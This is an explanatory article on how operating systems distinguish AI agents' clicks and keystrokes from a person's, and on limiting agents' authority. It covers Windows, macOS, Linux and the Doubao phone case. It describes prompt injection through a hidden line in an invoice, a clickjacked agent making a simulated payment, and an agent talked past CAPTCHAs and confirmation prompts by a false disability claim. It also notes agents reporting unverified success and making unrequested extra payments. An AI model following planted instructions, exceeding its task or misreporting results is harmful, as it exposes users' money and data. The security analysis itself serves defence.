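# How operating systems can tell AI agents from people and limit what agents may do

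## How an operating system decides who is acting

An operating system such as Windows, macOS, Linux or Android starts programs and controls their access to files, the screen, the microphone and the network. It does this by granting permissions to user accounts and to individual programs. This arrangement is based on the old assumption that a program running under someone's account does roughly what that person has just told it to do.

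AI agents fit the assumption badly. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal a person has set. A computer-use agent operates a computer or phone through the screen, the command line or programs' interfaces. It often runs inside the person's session, so it acts with the person's rights, and its clicks can look just like clicks from the person's mouse.

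Suppose a person has an invoice for 240 euros in their Documents folder and asks an agent to pay it through their bank's app. The agent should only read that invoice and prepare that payment. But the folder also holds tax returns, an employment contract and last year's invoices, and the bank's app can list old transactions, add payees and set up standing orders. On an ordinary computer, the agent can probably open all of those files and use all of those functions.

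### The permission check

Two pages of Windows documentation, Microsoft's *Access tokens* and Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects*, describe the check in enough detail to follow it from start to finish:

1. The person signs in. Windows compares the password with a security database and, if it matches, creates an access token. The token holds an identifier for the account, identifiers for the groups the account belongs to, an identifier for this sign-in session and a list of privileges.
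2. The person starts a program. The running program (a process) gets a copy of the token, as does every other process that runs on the person's behalf.
3. The program asks to open something, say the invoice file.
4. Windows looks up the file's security descriptor, which names the file's owner and contains an access control list. Each entry on the list allows or denies certain rights to one user or one group.
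5. Windows compares the entries with the identifiers in the token until it has granted or denied the request or has no entries left. Rights add up along the way: if one entry lets a group read the file and another lets a member of that group write to it, the member can do both.

Each Linux process has a user ID and group IDs, all integers, and a child process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The kernel, the core of the system, uses these IDs to decide which files the process may open.

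When the person starts an agent, its process gets the same token or user ID that a word processor would get. If the agent tries to open the invoice, the system finds that the account may read it and opens the file. If the agent tries to open the tax returns, the system makes the same comparison and opens those too. Microsoft's list of what a token contains has no entry for whether a person or a model chose the request, so the check cannot distinguish between them. A program's inherited authority is the set of rights it receives because it runs under a person's account, whether or not its task needs them.

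Inheritance is only the default. Windows has a function that makes a restricted copy of a token, with some privileges deleted and some identifiers disabled, and a Linux process can, within limits, switch to a different user ID. But somebody has to do this before the agent starts and know what to take away. Sophie Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that user accounts work as a security boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one. She sees no good way to give an agent access to everything on a laptop except the password manager, the bank and a few files of credentials.

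Permissions for individual programs add a second layer of control, but it helps less than one might hope. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to this feature in the company's Codex desktop app, lists two macOS permissions for the person to grant Codex: Screen Recording, which lets it see other apps, and Accessibility, which lets it click, type and navigate in them. Both are broad, so Codex also keeps its own list of apps that the person has approved. It cannot automate terminal apps, sign in as an administrator or approve the system's security and privacy prompts. These limits are sensible, but because the list of approved apps belongs to Codex, a person who wants to keep the agent out of a password manager has to rely on OpenAI as well as macOS.

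### Principals, least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term *principal* for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which is therefore accountable for what is done with them. The paper was written for shared machines with many users at terminals. On a home computer the principal is usually a user account, and on a phone it's often an app.

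A principal does not have to correspond to exactly one person. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user who has access to very valuable information but sometimes wants to use the computer for unrelated work. To prevent accidents, that user can sign in as a second principal that has no access to that information. They also imagine a principal that no one can use unless a whole committee agrees. The idea of giving one person several identities with different rights is therefore much older than AI agents, and the separate accounts that Windows can now create for agents derive from it.

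Their reason for the second identity is *least privilege*, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. In their paper's airline example, a human reservation agent may make and cancel reservations for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline withholds the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it, for example, goes to the right level of management. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when something has gone wrong. For the invoice, it would mean permission only to read one file and prepare one payment of 240 euros to one supplier.

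*Complete mediation* is the rule that every access to a protected resource must pass a permission check. Suppose a person lets an agent read the Documents folder on Monday and withdraws the permission on Tuesday. If the system saved Monday's result and reuses it to save time, the agent can still read the folder on Wednesday. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of such shortcuts for this reason. The "Always allow" button in Codex creates a related problem, even though the permission is still valid and the person can revoke it. They may have given it for one invoice, but it also covers whatever the agent does in the bank's app next month.

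Saltzer and Schroeder write that complete mediation requires a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". When an operating system gives a person and an agent the same identity, it can identify the account that made a request, but that identity doesn't show whether the person or the agent was acting.

They presented these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review, and a design that lets an agent inherit all of a person's authority deserves even closer review.

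### The confused deputy

Excess authority does harm even when a program works as its programmers intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write files in SYSX. Users could also name a file of their own for the compiler's debugging output.

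The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission to access that file, but the user did not. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. A *confused deputy* is a program like this, which uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

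The obvious fixes work poorly. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users might have good reason to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and a list of forbidden names would need constant updating. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to favour *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

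An agent paying an invoice is also a deputy that takes input from two sources. The person gives it the goal and the authority, and the supplier writes the invoice. If the supplier, or someone who has tampered with the file, adds a line telling payment software to send the last three bank statements to some address, the agent may use the person's rights to send them. This is called *prompt injection*, in which an agent mistakes text or images in the material it reads for instructions.

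The agent's case is worse than Hardy's because a language model does not separate commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection because a database engine can treat commands and data differently. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whether the words came from a recruiter who wants a CV assessed or from a candidate who hid an order to approve the CV inside it. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but he doubts that anyone will fix the vulnerability completely, and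 he advises developers to set fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do.

One such limit, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule is attractive, but it would stop the agent from paying the invoice. The supplier has no right to move money out of the person's account, so an agent that has read the supplier's invoice would lose that right. The person, or some program that never reads free text, would have to make the payment.

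### Three ways for an agent to act

How much an operating system can observe of all this depends on how the agent operates the machine.

The most general method uses screenshots and synthetic input, meaning clicks, touches or keystrokes that come from software instead of a physical device. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes how its model, Claude, operates a computer through a developer's application. The application sends Claude a request and a screenshot, and Claude returns an action, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down. The application carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, repeating the process until Claude returns no more actions. Claude can also return several actions together, such as a click, some typing and another screenshot. Because one batch may complete a whole multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want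 human confirmation to check before each action. Whether the system marks these clicks as artificial depends on the platform.

A screenshot may show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button. Most desktop systems have an accessibility interface that lets screen readers and other assistive software read and operate other programs' screens. Agents can use it too. It identifies a button as a button and lists its name, state and supported actions. An agent can invoke the button's "press" action without moving the pointer or generating a click. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* (2026), Codex reads this information on the Mac, while most of its rivals record the screen and simulate clicks.

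The structure that accessibility interfaces provide seems to help agents. Liu, Zhong and Shi (*TACTILE*, 2026) built a layer that tries the accessibility interface first, then text recognition, then plain visual control. Codex completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks within 100 steps with the layer, and 41.1% without it. They call the gains preliminary. They also warn that real applications often expose incomplete or misleading accessibility information, so the layer needs the two fallbacks and an agent may switch methods several times within a task.

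An agent can also skip the screen and use commands or program interfaces. It can read the invoice with a one-line command. For other services it may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program offers a set of named operations, and the agent calls them with structured data. OpenAI tells Codex users to prefer such a connection when an app has one. If the bank offered an operation called "prepare payment", the agent could send it an amount and an account number without clicking a button.

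In practice the methods overlap. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a separate guide for developers, recommends that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, write short scripts that operate the interface, and some of those scripts generate mouse clicks. *TACTILE* offers its click and typing functions as MCP tools. A system that watches only for synthetic clicks or guards only files will therefore miss some agent activity, because an agent can read the same invoice either by opening the file with a command or by reading it off the screen.

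### Who acted, and what the actor may do

*Attribution* means determining whether the person, the agent or some other program acted. It is easily confused with *authorization*, which means deciding what the actor may do.

Even if the bank could tell with certainty that an agent had filled in the payment form, it wouldn't know whether the person had asked the agent to pay this supplier 240 euros or hadn't asked for anything. With only that information, the bank could accept all agents or reject all of them. To accept some of their payments and reject others, it would also need a rule about payments.

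Or suppose the bank lets the person set a rule that allows only payments to this supplier that day, up to 240 euros. The rule would stop a payment of 2,400 euros no matter who entered it. But if the person later denies approving a payment within the limit, the rule won't help settle the dispute, because the bank's record shows only the customer's account. The default today is similar. OpenAI advises people to review Codex's actions on websites as if they were their own, because sites may treat its clicks and form submissions "as coming from your account".

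Saltzer and Schroeder found the same split in how systems control access. Some systems check a list. Each running program carries a label for the user accountable for it, and the system admits the program if that label is on the list. Others check a ticket, such as one of Hardy's capabilities, and admit any program that presents a valid one. A ticket can limit access to a single file without identifying who used it. Saltzer and Schroeder concede that it can be hard to establish who is accountable in ticket systems.

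An operating system can enforce a rule that treats agents differently from people only if it can tell them apart, and even then somebody has to write the rule.

### Where the harm comes from

An agent that inherits a person's authority can do damage by making a mistake, following instructions that somebody planted in what it reads, or doing more than the person asked.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, so an agent might report an invoice as paid when the payment form had rejected the account number. It might also misread a decimal point. Larger accidents may already have happened. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a December 2025 blog post, mentions a Google agent that wiped a user's entire disk, though its source is a Reddit thread.

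Prompt injection makes inherited authority especially dangerous, because the attacker will look for whatever the agent can reach. An attacker who hides a line in an invoice can target bank statements only because the agent can open them.

Steps beyond the request are harder to recognise as a fault. The agent finds a second unpaid invoice in the folder and pays that as well, or it saves the supplier as a trusted payee to make next month's payment quicker. Nobody has attacked the agent, and each step works, but it has understood the goal more broadly than the person meant it. OpenAI tells developers to limit access to what the task needs, to treat nothing on the screen as permission, and to leave people in control of purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. This is good advice, but it depends on each developer following it.

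The permission check lets all of this through because the account is allowed to read those files and make those payments. Narrower permissions would block much of it without the system having to determine whether the agent was careless, deceived or overeager. This is a strong argument for least privilege, but the permissions have to be right. Suppose a fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number on the invoice with their own and changed nothing else. The agent reads the one file it may read and prepares one payment of exactly 240 euros. Only a rule that already contained the supplier's real account number would stop the payment.

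## What desktop systems know about a click or keystroke

If a bank wants a person, not an agent, to press the "Pay" button in its desktop app, the app needs *input provenance*, a trustworthy record of where an input event came from. Windows, macOS and Linux all keep some information about an event's origin, but they differ in how much they keep and how much of it reaches the app.

### Windows

When the person presses the mouse button, the mouse's driver reports the press to the window manager, the part of Windows that works out which window should receive the input. Windows first passes the event to any program that has installed a *low-level hook*, a function that inspects input across the whole desktop. Then it sends a message to the bank's app, and the app makes the payment.

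An agent can start the same process with the Windows function SendInput. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, a program passes it a list of key presses, mouse movements and clicks, and Windows inserts them into the ordinary keyboard or mouse stream. A post on one of Microsoft's developer blogs calls it a backdoor into the mechanism that the mouse and keyboard drivers use. Windows inserts the list as one block, so the person's own clicks can't fall in the middle of it. The function doesn't reset the keyboard first, so a person holding down Shift may change what the agent types.

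Windows marks mouse and keyboard events that come from software. Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes the data a mouse hook receives, including one flag for these "injected" events and a second for those sent by a program with a lower trust level. Keyboard hooks get the same two flags. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* lists the fields in a keyboard record as a key code, a hardware scan code, the flags, a time and extra information. The record has no field for the identity of the program that sent the keystroke.

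A hook also has drawbacks for a bank. It would receive keystrokes meant for other programs, as a keylogger does, and it might stop working without warning. Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function* explains that a keyboard hook has a time limit, at most one second on recent versions of Windows 10. If the hook takes too long, Windows removes it, and the program has no way to find out.

Since Windows 8, an application has been able to check the source of a click directly. While handling the click, the bank's app can call the function described in Microsoft's *GetCurrentInputMessageSource*, which returns the type of device and the origin of the message. Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_ORIGIN_ID* lists four possible origins: hardware, injected, system and unavailable. If an ordinary agent used SendInput to press "Pay", the function would return "injected". The app receives this information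 only if its programmer included the call.

Windows also returns "hardware" for input from software that has an attribute called UIAccess, so the label doesn't prove that a click was physical. Microsoft intends UIAccess for screen readers and other assistive programs. Without this exception, an app that rejected injected clicks would lock out people who cannot use a mouse.

Windows blocks some input generated by software. It gives each running program an *integrity level*, a rank of trustworthiness stored in the program's access token. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, written for Windows Vista, a standard user's programs normally run at medium, programs with administrator rights at high, and system services at system. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) lets a program inject input only into programs at its own level or below.

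UIPI protects the dialog in which Windows asks for consent to an administrative change. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* explains that the dialog runs at a higher level so that malicious software cannot simulate the person's answer. In *SendInput fails on UAC prompt*, a developer reports that even a program running at system level could not operate the dialog. That fits Microsoft's explanation that a program can reach system-level windows only if it starts on the separate desktop where Windows shows the dialog.

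An agent may not detect that its input was blocked. Microsoft warns that when UIPI blocks SendInput, neither the function's return value nor its error code indicates that UIPI was the cause. This is a problem for an agent that sometimes assumes an action worked, as Anthropic says Claude does.

None of this protects the bank's app from the agent, because both normally run at the medium level, and Microsoft says programs at that level can interact with one another without restriction. Starting the agent at the low level would stop it from clicking in the bank's app, but also in nearly everything else. The agent could still request the text in many higher-level windows, because UIPI generally blocks messages that change a window but allows messages that read one.

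UIAccess lets assistive software past these barriers. The program must have a digital signature, declare UIAccess in its manifest (a file of settings built into the program), and be in a protected folder such as Program Files. If an administrator starts it, it runs at high integrity. Microsoft forbids UIAccess for programs that aren't assistive technology, but the technical conditions cover who signed a program and where it is installed, and can't establish that it only carries out a disabled person's choices.

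### macOS

A Mac program generates a click by creating an event and posting it. According to Apple's *post(tap:)* documentation, macOS inserts the event into the stream just before any *event taps* at that point, and the event passes through them. A tap is a function that intercepts input, much like a hook on Windows. The posted click then reaches the bank's app much as a mouse click would. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* also lists functions for tapping the events of a single process and for posting an event to one.

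Unlike Windows, macOS asks the person before letting a program monitor or send input. In *Programmatically press "delete" or "cmd + v" in sandboxed app*, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, says macOS has required explicit approval since version 10.15, released in 2019. He adds that he had last looked into this for monitoring input, not for sending it. The two are separate privileges, so a program can have permission to monitor the keyboard without permission to send keystrokes.

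The approval reveals little about the program that receives it. *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post* describes a tool that remembers what a person has copied. When the person picks an old item, the tool puts it on the clipboard and posts the keystroke for "paste". It needs approval on the Accessibility page of the Mac's privacy settings, although it doesn't use the accessibility interface. Apple's App Store reviewers rejected it twice, saying that accessibility features may not be used for purposes other than accessibility. Quinn replied in the same thread that the privileges for posting and listening work even in the restricted environment that the App Store requires, but that he couldn't speak for the reviewers.

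Agents use the same route as the clipboard tool. The source code of Common Agent Runtime's *car-desktop 0.7.0*, a toolkit for building agents, uses Apple's ordinary event functions to create clicks and keystrokes. It includes sensible precautions, such as keeping clicks inside the target window, limiting their rate and stopping everything when the person presses Escape twice. These precautions are part of the toolkit, and macOS would still post events for an approved program that had none of them.

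Apple's event format also has a field for the process number of the program that created an event, which taps and the receiving application can read. This may be more useful than the Windows flag, because the bank's app could try to trace a click to the program that made it. The app would then have to know what that program was and whether the program or the person chose to make the click. The approval in the privacy settings doesn't help with that, because it applies to the program as a whole and covers a click on the "Pay" button as well as one on a search box.

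### Linux under X11 and Wayland

On Linux, the kernel turns signals from the mouse into events, and a display system delivers them to applications. Most large distributions have moved from the X11 display system to its successor, Wayland.

X11 comes from a time when people trusted the programs on their screens. The X server reads the kernel's events and sends them to the right window. Any program connected to the server can use an extension called XTEST to make it generate a click, without asking the user for permission. The server attributes the click to a virtual test device, and an application that uses a newer input extension can look up which device an event came from, but few applications have a reason to. A program can also use an older method to send an event straight to another program's window. X11 marks those events with a flag, and some programs ignore events that have it.

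Wayland puts a *compositor*, the program that draws the windows, in charge of input. Under the core protocol, an ordinary program cannot send clicks to another program's window or watch what the person types there. An agent or remote-desktop tool that needs to send such input can use the remote-desktop portal, a service that asks the person whether the program may control the pointer, keyboard or touchscreen. If the person agrees, the program can send its input through the portal or through libei, a library for emulated input that gives it its own channel to the compositor.

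The compositor can therefore distinguish this input from the mouse's and can close the channel. But it normally passes the click to the bank's app as a standard Wayland message containing a serial number, a time, the button and whether it was pressed or released. The message has no field for origin, so although Wayland keeps better information about the sender than the Windows flag provides, the app doesn't receive it.

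Programs can also bypass the portal. Some compositors let programs create virtual pointers without asking the person, and a program with enough privileges can create a virtual device in the kernel. The Linux accessibility interface has its own connection between programs, so an agent can invoke a button's "press" action without sending a click through the compositor.

### When assistive software became a way in

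Security researchers noticed the problem with accessibility interfaces long before anyone used them for AI agents. Jang, Song and colleagues (2014) studied what an attacker who controlled one ordinary program on a device could do through the device's features for disabled users. Their paper, *A11y Attacks* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"), covers Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4 and describes twelve attacks, eleven of them new.

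"A11y Attacks: Exploiting Accessibility in Operating Systems" argues that a safe system needs three checks on accessibility input. The assistive program should check that the input comes from the person, the operating system should check which applications the assistive program may control, and the application should be able to treat such input differently from a real click. None of the four platforms studied had all three. Windows and Android had partial checks in the operating system, while Ubuntu and iOS had none. Applications on all four platforms had no precise way to determine whether input came from hardware or the accessibility library.

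One Windows attack used the file manager, which asks for confirmation before it copies a file into a system folder. Unlike the protected consent dialog, the file manager's dialog ran at medium integrity, so another program at that level could click "Continue". Another attack used the eye icon that reveals a password. Windows stopped other programs from reading the password box directly, but a program could click the icon and take a screenshot of the password.

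Ubuntu had a more basic fault, a failure of complete mediation. Its accessibility library blocked one function from reading the text in a password box but let another copy the same text to the clipboard without a check.

Jang and colleagues traced much of this to a sensible engineering decision to make the standard buttons on all four systems handle an accessibility request much like a real click. On Android, a finger's tap and a request from assistive software both ended up calling the same function. Every app built from standard buttons therefore worked with assistive software without any effort from its programmers. But programmers who wanted an app to treat real clicks and accessibility requests differently had to replace the standard buttons with their own.

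Their study shows what was possible but doesn't measure how often it happened. They did the analysis by hand and say it isn't exhaustive. They tested all the Windows attacks with working programs, but for controlling apps on the other systems, they mainly wrote short samples to confirm that the clicks went through.

Some of this has changed. Apple closed the route to fake touches and screenshots on the iPhone in iOS 7, before the paper appeared. The Mac's separate privileges for listening and posting resemble the paper's first recommendation, to split permission to read other apps from permission to control them. Wayland's portal adds a check that Ubuntu lacked in 2013. The paper also recommended letting developers label individual buttons to restrict assistive software's access to them, and Android now has such a label for sensitive screen elements.

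Windows seems to have changed less. According to Microsoft's current documentation, programs can still send input to other programs at the same level. The origin label predates the paper, since it arrived with Windows 8. It also doesn't meet the paper's standard, because it labels input from some assistive software as "hardware".

The bigger change is that people now choose to install the program that sends the clicks. The attacker in 2014 had to get malicious software onto the machine, and a permission prompt gives the person a chance to refuse it. People approve the prompt for an agent because the agent won't work otherwise. If a line hidden in an invoice later misleads the agent, the agent already has permission to send clicks.

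### The missing record

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) sorts the risks into seven classes and lists a lack of input provenance tracking among the underlying flaws. The paper uses "provenance" for both the source of the text an agent reads, such as whether an instruction came from the person or a web page, and the source of an action, such as whether the person or the agent clicked. A system could solve either problem without solving the other. For example, even if it labeled every click correctly, an agent could still follow instructions written in an invoice.

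Their clearest example of the second problem is a test on Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser. They asked it to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page showed an "Enter the blog" button placed exactly over a hidden form on another site. Submitting the form made a simulated payment. Operator clicked the only button it could see, which submitted the form. In the logs, the payment looked just like one the user had made.

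Jones and colleagues recommend that each of an agent's actions carry a cryptographic tag identifying the agent, and that payments require the person to sign in again. The tag would have shown the other site that an agent was making the payment, and the new sign-in would have given the person a chance to stop it.

The test is good evidence that the failure can happen but weaker evidence of how common it is. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made, and they say OpenAI has since added protections. They also say they reproduced the same classes of weakness in several of Microsoft's internal agents, but give few details.

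### Software-generated input and agents

The bank can't treat all injected input as an agent's, because where the input came from and who chose the action are separate facts. They can combine in four ways.

| | A person chose the action | An agent chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Software generated the input** | Someone dictates a command, uses a screen reader, works through a remote desktop or lets a password manager fill in a form | An agent calls SendInput or posts a macOS event |
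| **The input arrived through a device connection** | Someone clicks with a mouse | An agent's input arrives as a mouse's would |

Many cases fall in the upper left cell. Microsoft's *INPUT structure (winuser.h)* says that the format for synthetic keystrokes also supports handwriting and voice recognition. The Windows touch keyboard sends its text to the system through software. The Mac clipboard tool posts a keystroke each time a person chooses something to paste. When an employee works from home on an office computer, software on that computer may have to recreate every click. A bank that refused all injected input would turn away many customers who use such software, along with the agents.

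A system also can't safely trust all input that appears to come from hardware (the lower right cell). *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) shows that an agent's input can reach a computer through a standard keyboard and mouse connection, so even an accurate hardware label doesn't establish that a person chose the action.

Some actions are hard to classify as a person's or an agent's. Someone who says "click Pay" to voice-control software has chosen the click, while someone who says "pay the invoice" to an agent has chosen the goal and left the clicks to the agent. A person who cannot use a mouse may well prefer the agent, which is then also their assistive technology. A bank might reasonably want to know which happened, but its app may be unable to tell the two clicks apart.

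The injected flag is still useful. If the bank's app suddenly receives injected clicks from a customer who has never used software of this kind, that is a reason to look more closely, but not enough to justify refusing the payment.

### Whether behaviour could fill the gap

Behaviour may help distinguish agents from people when the system's record doesn't. A person often moves the pointer along a slight curve and slows down near the button, while a simple agent moves it straight to a coordinate and clicks. People also type unevenly and pause to read.

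Jones and colleagues judge that behavioural heuristics are generally insufficient for telling agents and users apart. This seems plausible, but they don't report an experiment that measures how well such heuristics work.

An agent's timing depends partly on how it was built. Common Agent Runtime's toolkit waits eight milliseconds after each event and limits the rate of events, but another toolkit would produce a different rhythm. A detector trained on older agents might therefore miss newer ones. It would also have little input to analyze when an agent worked through the accessibility interface or commands. People and agents also share sessions. For example, a person may type a payment amount, let the agent find the account number and then press "Pay". A detector that judges the session as a whole could detect the agent but wrongly attribute the person's final click to it.

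Even a good detector would produce many false alarms when agents make up a small share of the traffic. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which agents make 1,000, and its detector flags 90% of the agents' payments and 1% of the people's. It would flag 900 payments by agents and 990 by people, so more than half of the flagged payments would be mistakes. That proportion would fall as agents became more common.

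A detector trained on people who use a mouse and keyboard might also misclassify people who use other input methods as machines. Someone who uses voice control may click without moving the pointer first, and dictation can deliver a whole sentence at once. A person who operates the computer with a single switch may have very regular timing, because the software steps through the options at a fixed speed. A false-positive rate of 1% could therefore mean that the same one customer in a hundred fails every time, which is less tolerable than each customer having a slight chance of an occasional extra check.

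The consequences for those customers could be serious. They might have to telephone the bank for each payment, give up their privacy by asking somebody else to make it, or lose access to the account. The bank could exempt people who say they use assistive technology, but it would need some way to confirm this. In one of the tests by Jones and colleagues, a claim to have a motor impairment was enough to get an agent past CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and confirmation prompts. An agent, or whoever was misleading it, could make the same claim to a bank.

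Unusual behaviour is a better reason to ask for confirmation than to refuse. The bank could ask for proof that a person is present when it detects an unusual pattern. But disabled people must be able to complete the confirmation, or it will shut them out too. Jang and colleagues suggested reading the question aloud to blind users and accepting an answer on the F or J key, which people can find by touch. They also suggested a voice prompt for people who have difficulty with fine movements. They admitted that such methods wouldn't suit everyone.

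The bank could also compare each customer with their own past behaviour instead of with an average person. A customer who has used a screen reader for years would then no longer stand out, but one who broke a wrist last week and started dictating would. If a customer let an agent pay the invoices every month, the agent's clicks would gradually become part of the account's expected pattern.

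## The Doubao phone: apps that could not tell agent from owner

In December 2025, Chinese banks and other large companies faced the attribution problem in practice when an agent built into a phone's system software tapped through their apps.

The agent was the Doubao phone assistant from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance released a preview on 1 December on ZTE's Nubia M153, an Android phone. The owner states a goal, and the assistant opens apps, reads their screens and taps their buttons. In ByteDance's demonstration, it recognised a product in a social media post, compared prices in several shops and placed an order with the cheapest, leaving the payment to the owner. *Why ByteDance's AI phone is getting blocked by China's biggest apps* (Singh, 2025) reports that ZTE released only 30,000 phones and that they sold out quickly.

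### Five days in December

Owners ran into trouble almost at once. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that when owners had the assistant run WeChat, Tencent's app for messages, payments and much else, they saw an error about an abnormal "login environment" and WeChat logged them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing. The WeChat team denied taking deliberate action against Doubao and suggested that its existing security controls had reacted.

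Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and several of its sister apps went further and refused logins on the phone even when the owner opened the apps by hand, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI系統級控制權開打 騰訊、阿里禁豆包AI手機登錄*, a Taiwanese news report from that week. The payment app Alipay also blocked Doubao.

ByteDance replied on 3 December that it had not hacked anything and that the assistant would not make payments or confirm the owner's identity. Two days later it withdrew some functions. According to 站长之家's *豆包手机助手调整AI操作手机能力*, these were operating banking and online payment apps, collecting the rewards that apps offer to active users, and playing some ranked games. ByteDance said it hoped to work out clear rules with the app companies rather than see people barred from using AI altogether.

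### What INJECT_EVENTS allows

The assistant could tap in other companies' apps because it held an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS. Software with this permission can put touches and key presses into the phone's input stream and send them to any app's window.

Android grants some permissions automatically when a person installs an app, and asks the person about others, such as use of the camera. It grants INJECT_EVENTS, a *signature* permission, only to software with the same digital signature as the part of the system that defines the permission. In practice, this means software signed by the phone's manufacturer, so an ordinary app from a store cannot get the permission by asking the owner. One expert told Li and colleagues that ZTE had in effect set up the assistant as part of the operating system.

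Android normally keeps apps well apart. Each app runs under its own user ID, so a shopping app can't open the bank app's files. The assistant can get around this separation without opening those files. It taps "Pay", and the bank's app, which has already signed the customer in, sends the payment using its own access to the account. Android doesn't block the payment because the bank's app is only doing what it is always allowed to do. The bank doesn't have to offer the assistant an interface for programs either.

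Li and colleagues, like some other accounts of the case, also say that INJECT_EVENTS lets the assistant read the screen, but the permission covers only input. Reading the screen takes a separate permission, and it's less certain which one Doubao holds. A post on a Chinese developer site, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, identifies it as CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT. Android apps can mark a window as secure so that it appears black in screenshots and recordings, and banks do this for pages with passwords or balances. Software with CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT can create a virtual display that shows those windows normally. The post explains this convincingly from Android's source code, but offers no evidence from Doubao's own software that the assistant has the permission. ByteDance has acknowledged INJECT_EVENTS, but the stronger claim that Doubao can see banks' secure windows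 is still unconfirmed.

ByteDance says the assistant uses INJECT_EVENTS only with the owner's explicit consent. Android doesn't enforce that promise, because it never prompts the owner to approve a signature permission. ZTE decided to grant the permission. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that an e-commerce executive thought ByteDance had chosen ZTE because Huawei and Xiaomi, which are building their own assistants, would never have agreed.

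### Recognising the phone but not the tap

Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, writes that the banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Yet within days, two of their apps were warning customers about the assistant. It is unclear what prompted the warnings if the banks could not recognise the assistant.

The apps most likely identified the phone model or detected that the assistant was active. An Android app can read the model name of the phone it runs on, and 聯合新聞網 reports that banking apps introduced checks for AI control and screen sharing. These checks can establish that an agent might be acting, but not whether the agent or the owner tapped "Pay".

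Taobao's refusal to let owners log in by hand fits this explanation, and so does an episode from September 2026. ZTE's Nubia brand had launched a second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, and players of Tencent's game Honor of Kings complained that the game was throwing them out because of an "abnormal device environment". 世界新聞網's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* relays a test by a reporter who played briefly and received a one-minute ban for using a "third-party assistance tool". The reporter had never switched on the function that lets the assistant operate the screen, and ByteDance said the assistant had done nothing in the game. Tencent's customer service said it had heard similar complaints from other owners of that model and had passed the matter to its security team, but it wouldn't fully explain its detection methods.

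This was one reporter's test, and Tencent had not confirmed the cause of the ban. But if the account is accurate, the agent made no taps, so the game must have banned the player for using a Doubao phone.

Some apps may also have recognised patterns of behaviour. A security expert at a large internet company, quoted under a pseudonym in the same Taiwanese report on the December blocks, said apps such as WeChat detect "atypical user behaviour" when commands don't come directly from the user. That could explain why WeChat logged people out while the assistant was running. However, a pattern takes many taps to emerge, and it describes the whole session rather than any single tap.

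A company can block the agent by guessing which phone it is running on, if the company doesn't mind shutting out the owner too. That guess is much less useful in a dispute. A security executive quoted by Nikkei Asia asked whether the customer, Doubao or his company would be responsible if a customer told Doubao to transfer money, the money went to the wrong person and the customer complained. A record that the payment came from a Nubia M153 would not settle that question.

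### Is the owner's consent enough?

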